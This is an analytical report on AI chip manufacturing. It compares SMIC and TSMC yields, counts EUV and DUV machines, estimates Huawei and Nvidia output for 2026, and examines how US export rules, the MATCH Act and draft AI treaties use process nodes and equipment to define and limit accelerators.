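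| 140 mm² | 450 | 87% | 76% | 50% |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 67% | 45% | 14% |
| 665 mm² | 80 | 51% | 26% | 4% |

The higher yield of smaller dies explains why Huawei would replace the 910C with a chip that has less computing power. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a wafer supplies about 64 good dies of 400 mm², enough for 32 Ascend 950s, or about 16 H100-equivalents. The same wafer supplies only 21 good dies of 665 mm², enough for ten 910Cs, or about 8 H100-equivalents. The weaker chip therefore gives Huawei about twice as much computing power per wafer, but with no defects its advantage would be only about 15%.

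TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 is not viable for these chips because yields on large dies will be low, given the limits of DUV and the newness of the process. The table supports this reasoning, but Huawei avoided much of the problem by using smaller dies. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considered that approach, using advanced packaging to join the dies, along with a doubling of SMIC's wafer production.

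Published yields for SMIC are hard to interpret without knowing the die size. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, cites an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. A 20% yield implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre if the die is 665 mm², but 1.15 if it is a 140 mm² phone processor. At the higher defect density, only 1% of 400 mm² dies would be free of defects.

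Huawei can also use some defective dies. The 910B has 25 cores, and some models need only 20. If the cores occupy half of a 665 mm² die and a defect in a core disables only that core, then at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, accepting dies with at least 20 working cores raises the share of usable dies from 26% to 51%. Nearly all the remaining losses come from defects outside the cores.

Avoiding EUV lowers yield because it requires extra process steps, each of which can add defects. If a process needed 30% more steps, all equally clean, its defect density would rise from 0.10 to 0.13 per cm² and the yield of a 665 mm² die would fall from 51% to 42%. That loss is noticeable but much smaller than the difference in yield between a mature process and a poor one. TSMC's success in making the 826 mm² A100 without EUV also suggests that SMIC's reported yield problems have a lot to do with inexperience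 and restricted equipment, not just the lack of EUV.

### EUV machines per gigawatt

AI companies often measure new computing capacity by the electrical power it uses. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems costs roughly $50 billion, according to Patel, who works out how many EUV machines it takes to make the chips:

1. A gigawatt needs about 55,000 N3 wafers. Each goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million exposures.
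2. The 5 nm-family wafers and the memory bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it manages about 590,000 exposures a year.
4. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

At $300 to $400 million each, those machines cost about $1.2 billion in total, a small fraction of the cost of the data centre, and they can make another gigawatt of chips the next year. The number of machines needed depends heavily on how fast they process wafers. At 136 wafers an hour, the speed used in the 2020 comparison of EUV and immersion machines, the same work would take only 1.9 machines.

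About 40% of the EUV exposures needed for each gigawatt go into memory, so an EUV quota that counted only processor wafers would miss them. TSMC uses up to 14 EUV layers on N5, so the 6,000 N5-family wafers need at most 84,000 exposures. That leaves about 800,000 exposures for the 170,000 memory wafers, or nearly five per wafer.

Immersion DUV machines could easily supply the same number of patterned layers. In TSMC's N5, each EUV exposure replaces at least four immersion exposures. At that ratio, a gigawatt of accelerators that needs 2 million EUV exposures would need 8 million immersion exposures. The American Enterprise Institute puts the theoretical maximum for one immersion machine at 2.4 million exposures a year, so 3.3 machines could make them in a year, or about seven machines running at half that rate. Its figures imply that each machine costs roughly $55 to $80 million.

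This comparison suggests that a large foundry would have enough immersion machines to produce accelerators without EUV. But it covers only machine time. It leaves out the extra etching, cleaning and alignment that make multipatterning expensive, and it does not show that a fab could make Rubin with DUV.

### How many wafers DUV can supply

China has bought enough immersion lithography machines to test how much accelerator output depends on EUV. According to the American Enterprise Institute, ASML shipped 129 of these machines worldwide in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion sales that year, so they probably received about 90. The institute estimates that those 90 machines alone could support the production of several million 7 nm-class wafers, presumably per year.

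The arithmetic is sound as an upper limit. Ninety machines running nonstop could make 216 million exposures a year. The institute says that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that fabs without EUV must double or quadruple about a dozen of them. That makes roughly 92 to 116 exposures per wafer, so the machines could process about 2 million wafers a year. The total would be higher if older, cheaper machines printed the coarse layers, as they usually do.

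SMIC's actual capacity is much smaller, though estimates vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* put it at nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave what they called a conservative estimate of 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The newspaper Nikkei reported that China was starting fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

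Part of the difference may be that SemiAnalysis estimates what SMIC's lines could process, while Nikkei reports what they do process. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because SMIC as a whole used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*).

Even 60,000 wafers a month, or 720,000 a year, is well below the 2 million that one year's machine purchases could theoretically support. SMIC would need about 30 immersion machines to make 720,000 wafers a year at the theoretical maximum speed, or 60 at half speed. Many of the 90 machines probably went to fabs that make memory or older chips. SMIC also needs clean rooms, etching machines and measuring equipment, and US controls restrict some of these as well.

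According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong should reach several thousand 7 nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026. Nikkei reports that China wants 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. The second target equals almost 40% of the 1.3 million wafers that TSMC now processes each month on all its nodes. It is unclear whether China can expand so quickly, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, because foreign machines still far outperform Chinese ones.

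Huawei needs far less than that. The American Enterprise Institute puts Huawei's 2026 target at 1.6 million processor dies. At 64 good dies per wafer, that takes 25,000 wafers for the year, or about 3.5% of SMIC's advanced capacity under the 60,000 estimate. Patel and colleagues similarly conclude that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity.

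### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's accelerators would have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, or at most 6% given Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

The gap of about 26 times is the product of three smaller gaps. The table combines Epoch AI's totals with the die sizes given earlier.

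| | Huawei | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accelerators made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 |
| Average processor silicon in each | About 950 mm² | About 1,600 mm² | 1.7 |
| H100-equivalents per 1,000 mm² | 0.62 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 |

Lack of HBM is the main reason Huawei makes so few accelerators. Chinese firms stockpiled it before US export controls took effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement. They expected the Chinese memory company CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

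Epoch AI's figures for 2026 show how Huawei is getting around the shortage.

| Model | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---:|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese, similar to that in phones |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of Huawei's accelerators thus lack HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered the type of memory they use instead unsuitable for training leading models with modern methods or for running them on a large scale. Huawei reduced the disadvantage by reserving the 950PR for reading prompts. The chip's output still counts in full towards the 880,000 H100-equivalents, because that unit measures arithmetic but not memory. The total therefore probably overstates what Huawei's accelerators can do in practice.

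If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would fall to about one two-hundredth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI attributes this to Nvidia having 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. By 2028, it expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times as CXMT expands, and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times. Nvidia's output would still be about 100 times Huawei's, but processor performance would account for much more of the gap.

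HBM can be made without EUV, so a shortage of HBM does not necessarily reflect a shortage of EUV. Samsung and SK Hynix use EUV for some of their memory, but Micron made the HBM3E for some of Nvidia's H200 accelerators on a process without it. CXMT's main difficulty with HBM is stacking memory dies and connecting them with vertical wires, because it has lacked the equipment and experience to do so.

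Some analysts think processor wafers are the tighter constraint. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. That view may be right for the industry as a whole, because Huawei gets priority for much of the Chinese HBM, its competitors also need SMIC's wafers, and chips like the 950PR make HBM less important.

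The share of SMIC's advanced capacity that Huawei's accelerators would use depends on SMIC's yield and total capacity, neither of which is public. Huawei needs about 2.1 million dies for its Ascend 950s in 2026. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre and 60,000 wafers a month, those dies would take up about 5% of SMIC's advanced capacity. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre and Nikkei's figure of 20,000 wafers a month, they would take up 46%, leaving little room for phone processors and other companies' accelerators.

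### How much of the gap comes from lithography

EUV contributes to the last two rows of the comparison between Huawei and Nvidia. Nvidia's Blackwell is about 1.2 times as dense as N+3, and Rubin is about twice as dense. Huawei also uses less silicon per accelerator, by a factor of 1.7, partly because large dies yield poorly at SMIC. Even if lithography explained all of the 1.7 and a full factor of 2 in density, it would account for a factor of only 3.4. The remaining factor of nearly eight has other causes, chiefly memory and design.

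That division is approximate. A denser process also saves power, which lets designers run a chip faster, so some of what looks like better design comes from the process. The division may also credit too much to EUV, since SMIC's yields would probably still be worse than TSMC's if both companies had it.

Patel and colleagues estimated that if HBM were unlimited, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. Those chips would have the computing power of about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output. Huawei would narrow the gap this much without using any EUV machines.

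The five million 910Cs they estimate would contain 10 million dies, which would take about 480,000 wafers at 21 good dies per wafer. That is two-thirds of SMIC's advanced capacity by their count, but twice its advanced capacity by Nikkei's.

### Falling back to 7 nm

An EUV-based cap would miss more accelerator output than Huawei's production suggests, because TSMC could produce much more than SMIC without EUV. Patel's interviewer suggested that companies could return to 7 nm if EUV machines ran short. The interviewer guessed that the world had about as many 7 nm wafers as 3 nm wafers, around 150,000 a month, and that each 7 nm wafer would provide perhaps half as much computing power as a 3 nm wafer.

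The output formula gives a rough test of this idea. If a mature foundry made the 910C's dies at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, each wafer would supply about 41 good dies, or 16 H100-equivalents. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take 1.4 million wafers a year, a little under 120,000 a month. The interviewer guesses that enough 7 nm capacity already exists, though other customers are using it.

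The rest of the system would be much harder to supply. Those wafers would make about 29 million accelerators, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. With 128 GB of HBM each, they would need more than twice as much memory in total as Nvidia's chips. At the power consumption of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, they would draw about 42 gigawatts, compared with about 12 for the same number of H100-equivalents in Nvidia's Blackwell racks. A newer design would reduce these figures but could not remove the power disadvantage.

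Patel accepted that companies might go back to 7 nm if they became desperate for computing power, but thought the comparison was too generous. A large model runs on many chips that have to exchange data. He estimated that data moves at tens or even hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. A less dense process puts less computing power on each chip, so more of the data has to move between chips, where transfer is slower.

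As evidence, Patel says Blackwell can be about 20 times as fast as the H100's generation when running DeepSeek and Kimi models at 100 words or word fragments a second for each user. Its raw arithmetic is only two or three times as fast. The comparison shows that arithmetic speed can be a poor guide to performance, but it is weak evidence about nodes, because TSMC makes both generations with processes from its 5 nm family. Nvidia achieved most of the improvement through better connections and design. Patel says designers could bring some of these improvements, but not others, to a new 7 nm chip.

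Packaging more dies together, as Huawei has done with the 910C, would recover part of the loss. But Patel points out that companies with newer processes can do the same, so packaging more dies does not close the gap.

### EUV as a limit on quantity

The leading American accelerator designs now depend on EUV, so it is more useful for limiting production of the best accelerators than for identifying every accelerator. EUV machines are also too large and complex to make or install unnoticed. ASML ships each one in pieces on several planes, then spends months reassembling and testing it at the customer's fab.

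The supply of EUV machines is also slow to respond to demand, because the mirrors, light sources and moving stages come from specialised suppliers that cannot expand quickly. Patel expects ASML to make about 70 EUV machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. He thinks EUV machines will be the main constraint on the world's production of AI chips by 2028 or 2029.

Leading-edge wafers are already scarce. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC's N3 capacity one of the biggest constraints on AI in 2026, and expect TSMC to run its lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of the year. TSMC cannot add more capacity quickly because it first has to build the clean rooms. They say that for the next two years, a customer can get substantially more N3 wafers only if another customer gives some up. A cap on EUV production would therefore reduce output immediately, because there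 is no unused capacity to draw on first.

A freeze on new EUV machines would mainly slow future growth. Patel estimates that there are 250 to 300 machines now. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could make chips for about 70 to 85 gigawatts of Rubin systems a year if they made nothing else. He expects about 700 machines by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year, so a freeze now would remove more than half of the potential output in 2030.

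It would reduce today's production much less. Patel expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. If all of it used Rubin chips, making them would take about 70 EUV machines, roughly a quarter of those in use. The other machines mostly make chips for phones and computers, and ordinary memory, and chipmakers could move much of that capacity to AI.

AI companies would probably outbid other customers for whatever production a general cap allowed, as they already do for N3 wafers. A treaty that halved all EUV production could therefore cause a severe shortage of phones and laptops while barely affecting accelerators.

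To avoid this, a treaty could set a separate quota for EUV exposures on AI wafers. Ten gigawatts of Rubin systems a year, for example, would require about 20 million exposures. Inspectors could check the count against machine logs, but they would need another way to identify the AI wafers, because the machine processes all wafers the same way.

Anyone enforcing a quota on EUV exposures would also have to follow wafers between buildings, because TSMC is moving some N3 process steps to other fabs to free up capacity. The number of exposures per chip can also change, as it did when TSMC's N3E process used fewer EUV layers than the first version of N3. A quota would give foundries a reason to replace more EUV exposures with DUV.

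## How export rules and draft treaties use nodes and equipment

No treaty limits the production of AI accelerators, but US officials have written and revised legal definitions of them since October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Some of these definitions use process nodes or equipment, and companies have to apply them.

An export rule is easier to write than a production cap. It applies only to certain destinations, so even a loose definition doesn't affect most of the world's phones and laptops, and officials can license sales the definition covers by mistake. A cap on world production would apply everywhere, so its definition would have to be more selective.

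### Total processing performance

The main US definition of a controlled accelerator, entry 3A090 of the export-control list, sets no limit on process node. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction from the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls (BIS), reprints the entry. It uses a measure called total processing performance:

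TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, across all its processing units. Each multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so the TOPS or TFLOPS figure on the datasheet is usually 2 × MacTOPS. TPP is 2 × MacTOPS multiplied by bit length, so a chip doesn't score higher just because it runs faster on shorter numbers. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840 either way.

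BIS also uses a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of non-planar logic dies, in mm²

A planar transistor is flat, with the gate that switches it on top. In a non-planar transistor, the gate wraps around silicon that stands up as a fin or, in the newest processes, forms stacked sheets. Most foundries switched to fins at 16 or 14 nm. The process node therefore affects the result of a performance test that doesn't specify a node.

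A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table. The controls on category a are stricter.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---:|---:|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The entry exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the maker neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. It covers gaming chips above 4,800, but exporters can use a special licence exception for them.

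The density rows are meant to stop designers from avoiding the limit by dividing a powerful chip into weaker ones. The H100's 814 mm² die gives it a performance density of 19.5. If Nvidia cut the design into four, each piece would have a TPP of 3,960 but the same density, so it would still be in category a. Nvidia would have to cut the design into at least ten pieces to bring each one's TPP below 1,600, where the density rows no longer apply.

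Leaving planar dies out of the area count closes another loophole. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,300 and 400 mm² of 5 nm silicon has a density of 5.75, which puts it in category b. If BIS counted every die, the designer could add 400 mm² of cheap, planar 28 nm silicon, which would cut the density to 2.9 and take the chip out of category b. A 14 nm input-output die like the one in AMD's Rome processor does count, because GlobalFoundries makes it with FinFETs, which are not planar. A chip made entirely with planar transistors has no area to divide by, so the rule is best read as applying only the 4,800 TPP test to it.

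The next table applies the entry to chips discussed earlier, and to Nvidia's H20, a slower version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

| Chip | Process | TPP | Performance density | Within 3A090 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Apple A17 Pro (phone) | N3 | 280 | Under 3 | No |
| V100 | 12 nm | 2,000 | 2.5 | No |
| H20 | 4N | 2,368 | 2.9 | No |
| A100 | N7 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 4N | 5,285 | 8.7 | Yes, with exception |
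| Groq's first chip | 14 nm | 6,000 | 8.3 | Yes |
| Ascend 950 | N+3 | 8,000 | 10 | Yes |
| H100 | 4N | 15,840 | 19.5 | Yes |

The process node poorly predicts whether a chip falls within the entry. Groq's 14 nm chip does, while a phone processor on N3 is far outside it, with a TPP less than a fifth of the lowest threshold. A node limit at 7 nm-class would misclassify both. An EUV-based limit would also miss the A100 and the Ascend 950, which the performance test covers.

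Chip designers can get around a performance threshold by aiming just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 anyway. BIS had already rewritten the thresholds in October 2023, after finding that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as controlled ones.

The thresholds determine which sales need a licence, but BIS can change its licensing policy without revising them. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications case by case for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s, which include the H100.

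### The advanced-node boundary

US rules use the process node directly in a separate definition, "advanced-node integrated circuits". This covers logic chips made with non-planar transistors or at the 16/14 nm node or below. Memory chips have their own criteria, such as 128 or more layers for flash memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses this definition mainly to decide which fabs to restrict. A Chinese fab that makes advanced-node chips cannot freely buy US manufacturing equipment, whatever its chips are for. BIS (2023) justified the equipment controls by saying that the machines are essential to producing these chips and that the chips are critical for advanced weapons, supercomputers and AI.

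The definition includes every accelerator in the table above, even the V100, but it separates them very poorly from other chips. It also includes nearly every flagship phone processor since about 2015 and, because Intel introduced fins early, at 22 nm, most of Intel's PC processors since 2012. A production cap based on this definition would restrict much of the electronics industry.

A process-node threshold works better as an outer boundary that lets inspectors identify fabs they can ignore. A fab that makes only 40 nm chips for cars and appliances falls outside that boundary and would need little more than an occasional check that its processes had not changed.

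The non-planar test is also harder to evade than a test based on node names. Renaming a process doesn't change whether its transistors have fins, and an analyst can see fins in a cross-section of the chip under an electron microscope.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

A performance test is hard to apply inside a fab. Nvidia makes the H20 from the same die as the H100 by switching off part of it, so one wafer could supply either product. The foundry has to rely on what its customer says the chip will do.

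BIS changed the rules for foundries three months after the discovery of TSMC dies in a Huawei accelerator became public. Its earlier guidance had told them to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons why this was not enough:

- Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceed the performance thresholds.
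- A customer can order a die just below 50 billion and pay another company to package it into something more powerful.
- Contracts may forbid the foundry to examine the design file, and judging performance from the file is difficult anyway.

BIS concluded that controls should rely on facts a foundry can check. It called the process node "immediately verifiable by the foundry" and said that the foundry and the packaging company could together verify the transistor count.

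Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry or packaging company that exports a logic chip must presume that the chip belongs in category a and is meant for data centres if it has non-planar transistors or was made on a 16/14 nm or smaller process. Two kinds of evidence can overcome this presumption.

One is a statement of the chip's TPP and performance density from a designer that BIS trusts. BIS keeps a list of approved designers. It also accepts others headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, if they have no Chinese parent and agree to supply information for the foundry to pass on to BIS. Since 13 April 2026, those others must also have applied to join the approved list, and they lose their status 180 days after applying.

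The other kind of evidence is a transistor count below 30 billion for the finished package. The foundry can confirm the count itself if it packages the chip outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Otherwise, an approved packaging company must confirm it. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

A later paragraph of the same rule, read literally, requires companies to presume that chips *below* 30 billion transistors are controlled. This must be a drafting mistake, since it would cancel the exemption that the previous paragraphs create.

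### Counting transistors from the node and die area

The foundry can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the density of its process by the area of the die. The process node is therefore part of a measure of capacity, and the largest die allowed under the transistor limit shrinks as processes improve.

| Process | Density (MTr/mm²) | Die area at 30 billion transistors |
|---|---:|---:|
| TSMC N7 | 91 | 330 mm² |
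| SMIC N+3 | 113 | 265 mm² |
| TSMC N5 | 138 | 217 mm² |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | 134 mm² |

This estimate is deliberately high, because real chips never pack every part of the die as densely as the process allows. It would give the A100 75 billion transistors instead of its actual 54 billion. A 140 mm² phone processor on N3P would have 31 billion, just over the limit. For such cases, BIS lets the foundry estimate the number from the design file. Apple says the A17 Pro has 19 billion transistors, so phone processors can still add more before reaching the limit.

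The rule counts all the dies in a package together, so it covers accelerators built from small dies, such as AMD's MI300X. It would also have covered the dies that TSMC made for Huawei, which are about 665 mm² each and would hold some 60 billion transistors at N7's density. The older guidance applied only to products that also had high-bandwidth memory, which a foundry might never see if the customer had the wafers packaged elsewhere.

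Groq's chip has 26.8 billion transistors, so the foundry could overcome the presumption even though the chip's TPP of 6,000 is well above the limit. Designs that do a lot of arithmetic with few transistors are more likely to pass a transistor-count test, and an estimate based on transistor density is also lower for chips made on older processes.

Although the presumption covers many chips, BIS expected it to add only 375 licence applications a year, because most large designers can clear their products by attesting to them. This is a forecast, not a count, but it suggests that a very broad node limit can be workable if ordinary products are easy to clear.

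A treaty could copy that structure by counting every non-planar logic wafer towards the cap unless the foundry showed that the wafer was not for AI accelerators. It could not copy the list of trusted designers, because China would not accept a list that shut out its own companies, and the United States would not trust Huawei's own statements about a chip's performance. The transistor count would be easier to copy, because an inspector could measure the die, look up the process density and repeat the calculation.

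### EUV and overlay limits

The simplest equipment rule is the ban on sending EUV machines to China. The Dutch government has refused permission for such exports since 2019, and ASML has never shipped one there (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Customs officials can apply the ban without a performance test because ASML is the only seller and its EUV machines look nothing like its other products.

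DUV immersion machines are harder to divide into permitted and forbidden types, since they all use the same light and similar optics. Since October 2023, US rules have divided them by overlay, a measure of how accurately they align successive exposures. The strictest limits apply to machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, and a second group covers those between 1.50 and 2.40 nm.

Overlay is a sensible choice because multipatterning depends on it. A machine with poor overlay can still print the coarse layers of a car chip, but it will ruin more dies at 7 nm.

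No particular overlay value makes 7 nm production impossible. SMIC can buy machines that align to within 1.6 nm, just outside the most strictly controlled group, and it still made N+3. When a cut has a total margin of about 8 nm, a 0.1 nm difference in overlay matters very little. The limit makes advanced production less accurate and more expensive but does not prevent it.

For many of the less accurate machines, US restrictions also depend on the buyer. The United States claims authority over a machine made abroad if it is going to a fab that makes advanced-node chips, so the seller must find out what the fab makes. This is difficult at a site like SMIC's, where wafers can move between sanctioned and unsanctioned buildings.

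### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress want to replace much of this with rules that depend less on the buyer. Their bill, the MATCH Act, reached the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. It has 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors.

The bill has not become law. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* reported in the summer that neither the House nor the Senate had held a floor vote. In November, 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), citing the trade publication Digitimes, said supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence bill and lawmakers were still negotiating the text.

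The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version that went before the committee in April, would restrict "chokepoint" equipment throughout China and other countries of concern, including Russia and Iran. It would also restrict nearly all equipment, and the servicing of it, at particular facilities, including Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced-node chips. The bill uses the existing US definition of "advanced-node" as it stood on 1 January 2026. Foreign companies that already own fabs in China would keep an exemption.

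Equipment counts as a chokepoint if no country of concern makes anything comparable in high volume. Officials would review the list every year. This capability test is unusual because it depends on what China can make as well as on what the machine can do. It suits an export ban, which achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine at home. A production treaty would need the opposite approach, since a Chinese machine that matched ASML's would be one of the most important to monitor.

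The bill also sets a minimum list that includes equipment already on the main US control lists. It adds the control-list entry for less accurate immersion machines but removes one of its conditions, apparently the overlay limit. If so, the ban would cover immersion machines regardless of how accurately they align layers. This reading agrees with Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, which describes a countrywide ban on exports of DUV machines to China. According to the article, an amendment removed a similar ban on cryogenic etching tools from the original bill.

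The House text would give allied governments 240 days to adopt matching rules, with a possible 60-day extension, although press reports and the Senate sponsors put the period at 150 days. If those governments did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls directly to their companies' machines. It could do so by claiming authority over any machine that contains American parts or even chips made with American technology.

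The Senate sponsors mainly argue that restrictions on named buyers do not work. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) calls the current rules a patchwork that Beijing "easily bypasses using front companies". A countrywide rule avoids this problem because the seller needs to know only the type of machine and the country it is going to. But it also restricts fabs that make chips for cars and household goods, because they use the same immersion machines.

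ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that an administration can change today's rules at will, whereas a statute would make the controls almost impossible for a president to loosen. That is probably true while the law lasts, but the House substitute would expire after five years.

### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government rejects the bill. According to Stanciuc, a foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners" because each country should set its own export rules. In early December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported that members of the Dutch parliament had written to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it aims to protect. Prime minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "extremely unwise".

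According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Stanciuc reports that China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and 凤凰网 gives a share of about 20% for 2026.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would only make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster. ASML would benefit if Congress believed him, but the argument is reasonable, because Chinese fabs that can buy ASML machines have less reason to help a domestic supplier fix an inferior one. But China has been trying to replace foreign machines for years, and existing controls already give it a strong incentive.

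These objections are weaker against a treaty. If the Netherlands and China both signed it, no country would be imposing rules on another's companies, and Chinese toolmakers would face the same limits as ASML. Toolmakers would still lose sales, and could lose more, because a production cap would reduce demand for machines in every country.

### The 28 nm boundary in a draft treaty

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would lead to human extinction. A draft treaty published with it uses the process node to define a very broad category of advanced computer chips, those made on processes "at least as advanced as the 28 nanometer process node". It defines AI chips as the advanced chips designed primarily for AI.

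The node is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a chip to count as an AI chip. Under the draft, a 28 nm car chip is an advanced chip but not an AI chip, because it was not designed for AI. The draft's boundary is wider than the US boundary of 16/14 nm, since it includes 28 nm chips with planar transistors. One of those was Google's first TPU, which performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so has a TPP of 736, less than half the lowest US threshold.

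The wide boundary avoids excluding older accelerators, but separating AI chips from other chips then depends almost entirely on the words "designed primarily". A fab manager can tell whether a process is 28 nm or better, but would need to know about the design, and perhaps the customer's plans, to tell whether a 5 nm die is primarily for AI.

The draft measures quantity in H100-equivalents, each equal to a TPP of 15,840. Its monitoring rules apply to clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, twice the number the book describes as clearly safe. The draft's examples include an Nvidia GB200 rack, a group of 32 Google TPUs and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. Older chips still count toward the total, but for less. It takes 51 A100s or 127 V100s to equal 16 H100s, so a developer could not escape the limit by buying accelerators from an older node.

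### The November 2025 draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's November 2025 draft uses the same cluster limit to enforce a limit on training. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

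At peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. Running continuously, they would reach the treaty's approval threshold of 10^22 operations in a little over a week, but would take two years to reach its prohibition threshold of 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore do training that requires approval but would struggle to do training that the treaty prohibits. A process node has no comparable connection to how much training a developer can do.

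Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even this measure will not stay fixed. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years to give the same protection. This is one reason they would restrict AI research as well as hardware.

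The proposal would let accelerator production continue and track new accelerators from the factory to monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that this would let countries break out of the agreement quickly. They accept that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its accelerators and their supply chain. They keep the accelerators and the supply chain so that people can go on using existing AI models, and rely on monitoring to detect a breakout.

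### EUV machines as something to monitor

Neither draft uses EUV to decide which chips are AI chips. The online notes to the treaty in If Anyone Builds It recommend monitoring EUV machines along with high-bandwidth memory, logic die production, packaging, testing and server assembly. A missing EUV machine would be an early warning that someone was building a secret fab. The draft's definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment covers lithography in general, so it would also include the DUV machines that SMIC uses for Ascend chips.

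The notes propose stricter rules for trade in manufacturing equipment than for trade in accelerators. An accelerator is useful for only a few years, but a fab can keep making new ones. A country could join the treaty, import the equipment, build an industry and then withdraw. Sales of AI chips between members would therefore normally go ahead, while sales of equipment would have no presumption of approval.

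The notes describe AI accelerators as "easily differentiated" from phone chips, while acknowledging that some of the same processes produce both. They cite the large amount of high-bandwidth memory in current AI chips and the chips' specialised matrix units. This is mostly right for finished Nvidia products. It is less convincing for Huawei's, about half of which lack high-bandwidth memory. Memory also does not help identify chips on a wafer, because it is added later.

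### A ban on new accelerators

The notes also propose an actual limit on production. Countries could ban the production of all new AI chips if monitoring and smuggling prevention proved impossible. A ban would remove the risk of someone diverting new chips, but it would also prevent every useful application of those chips.

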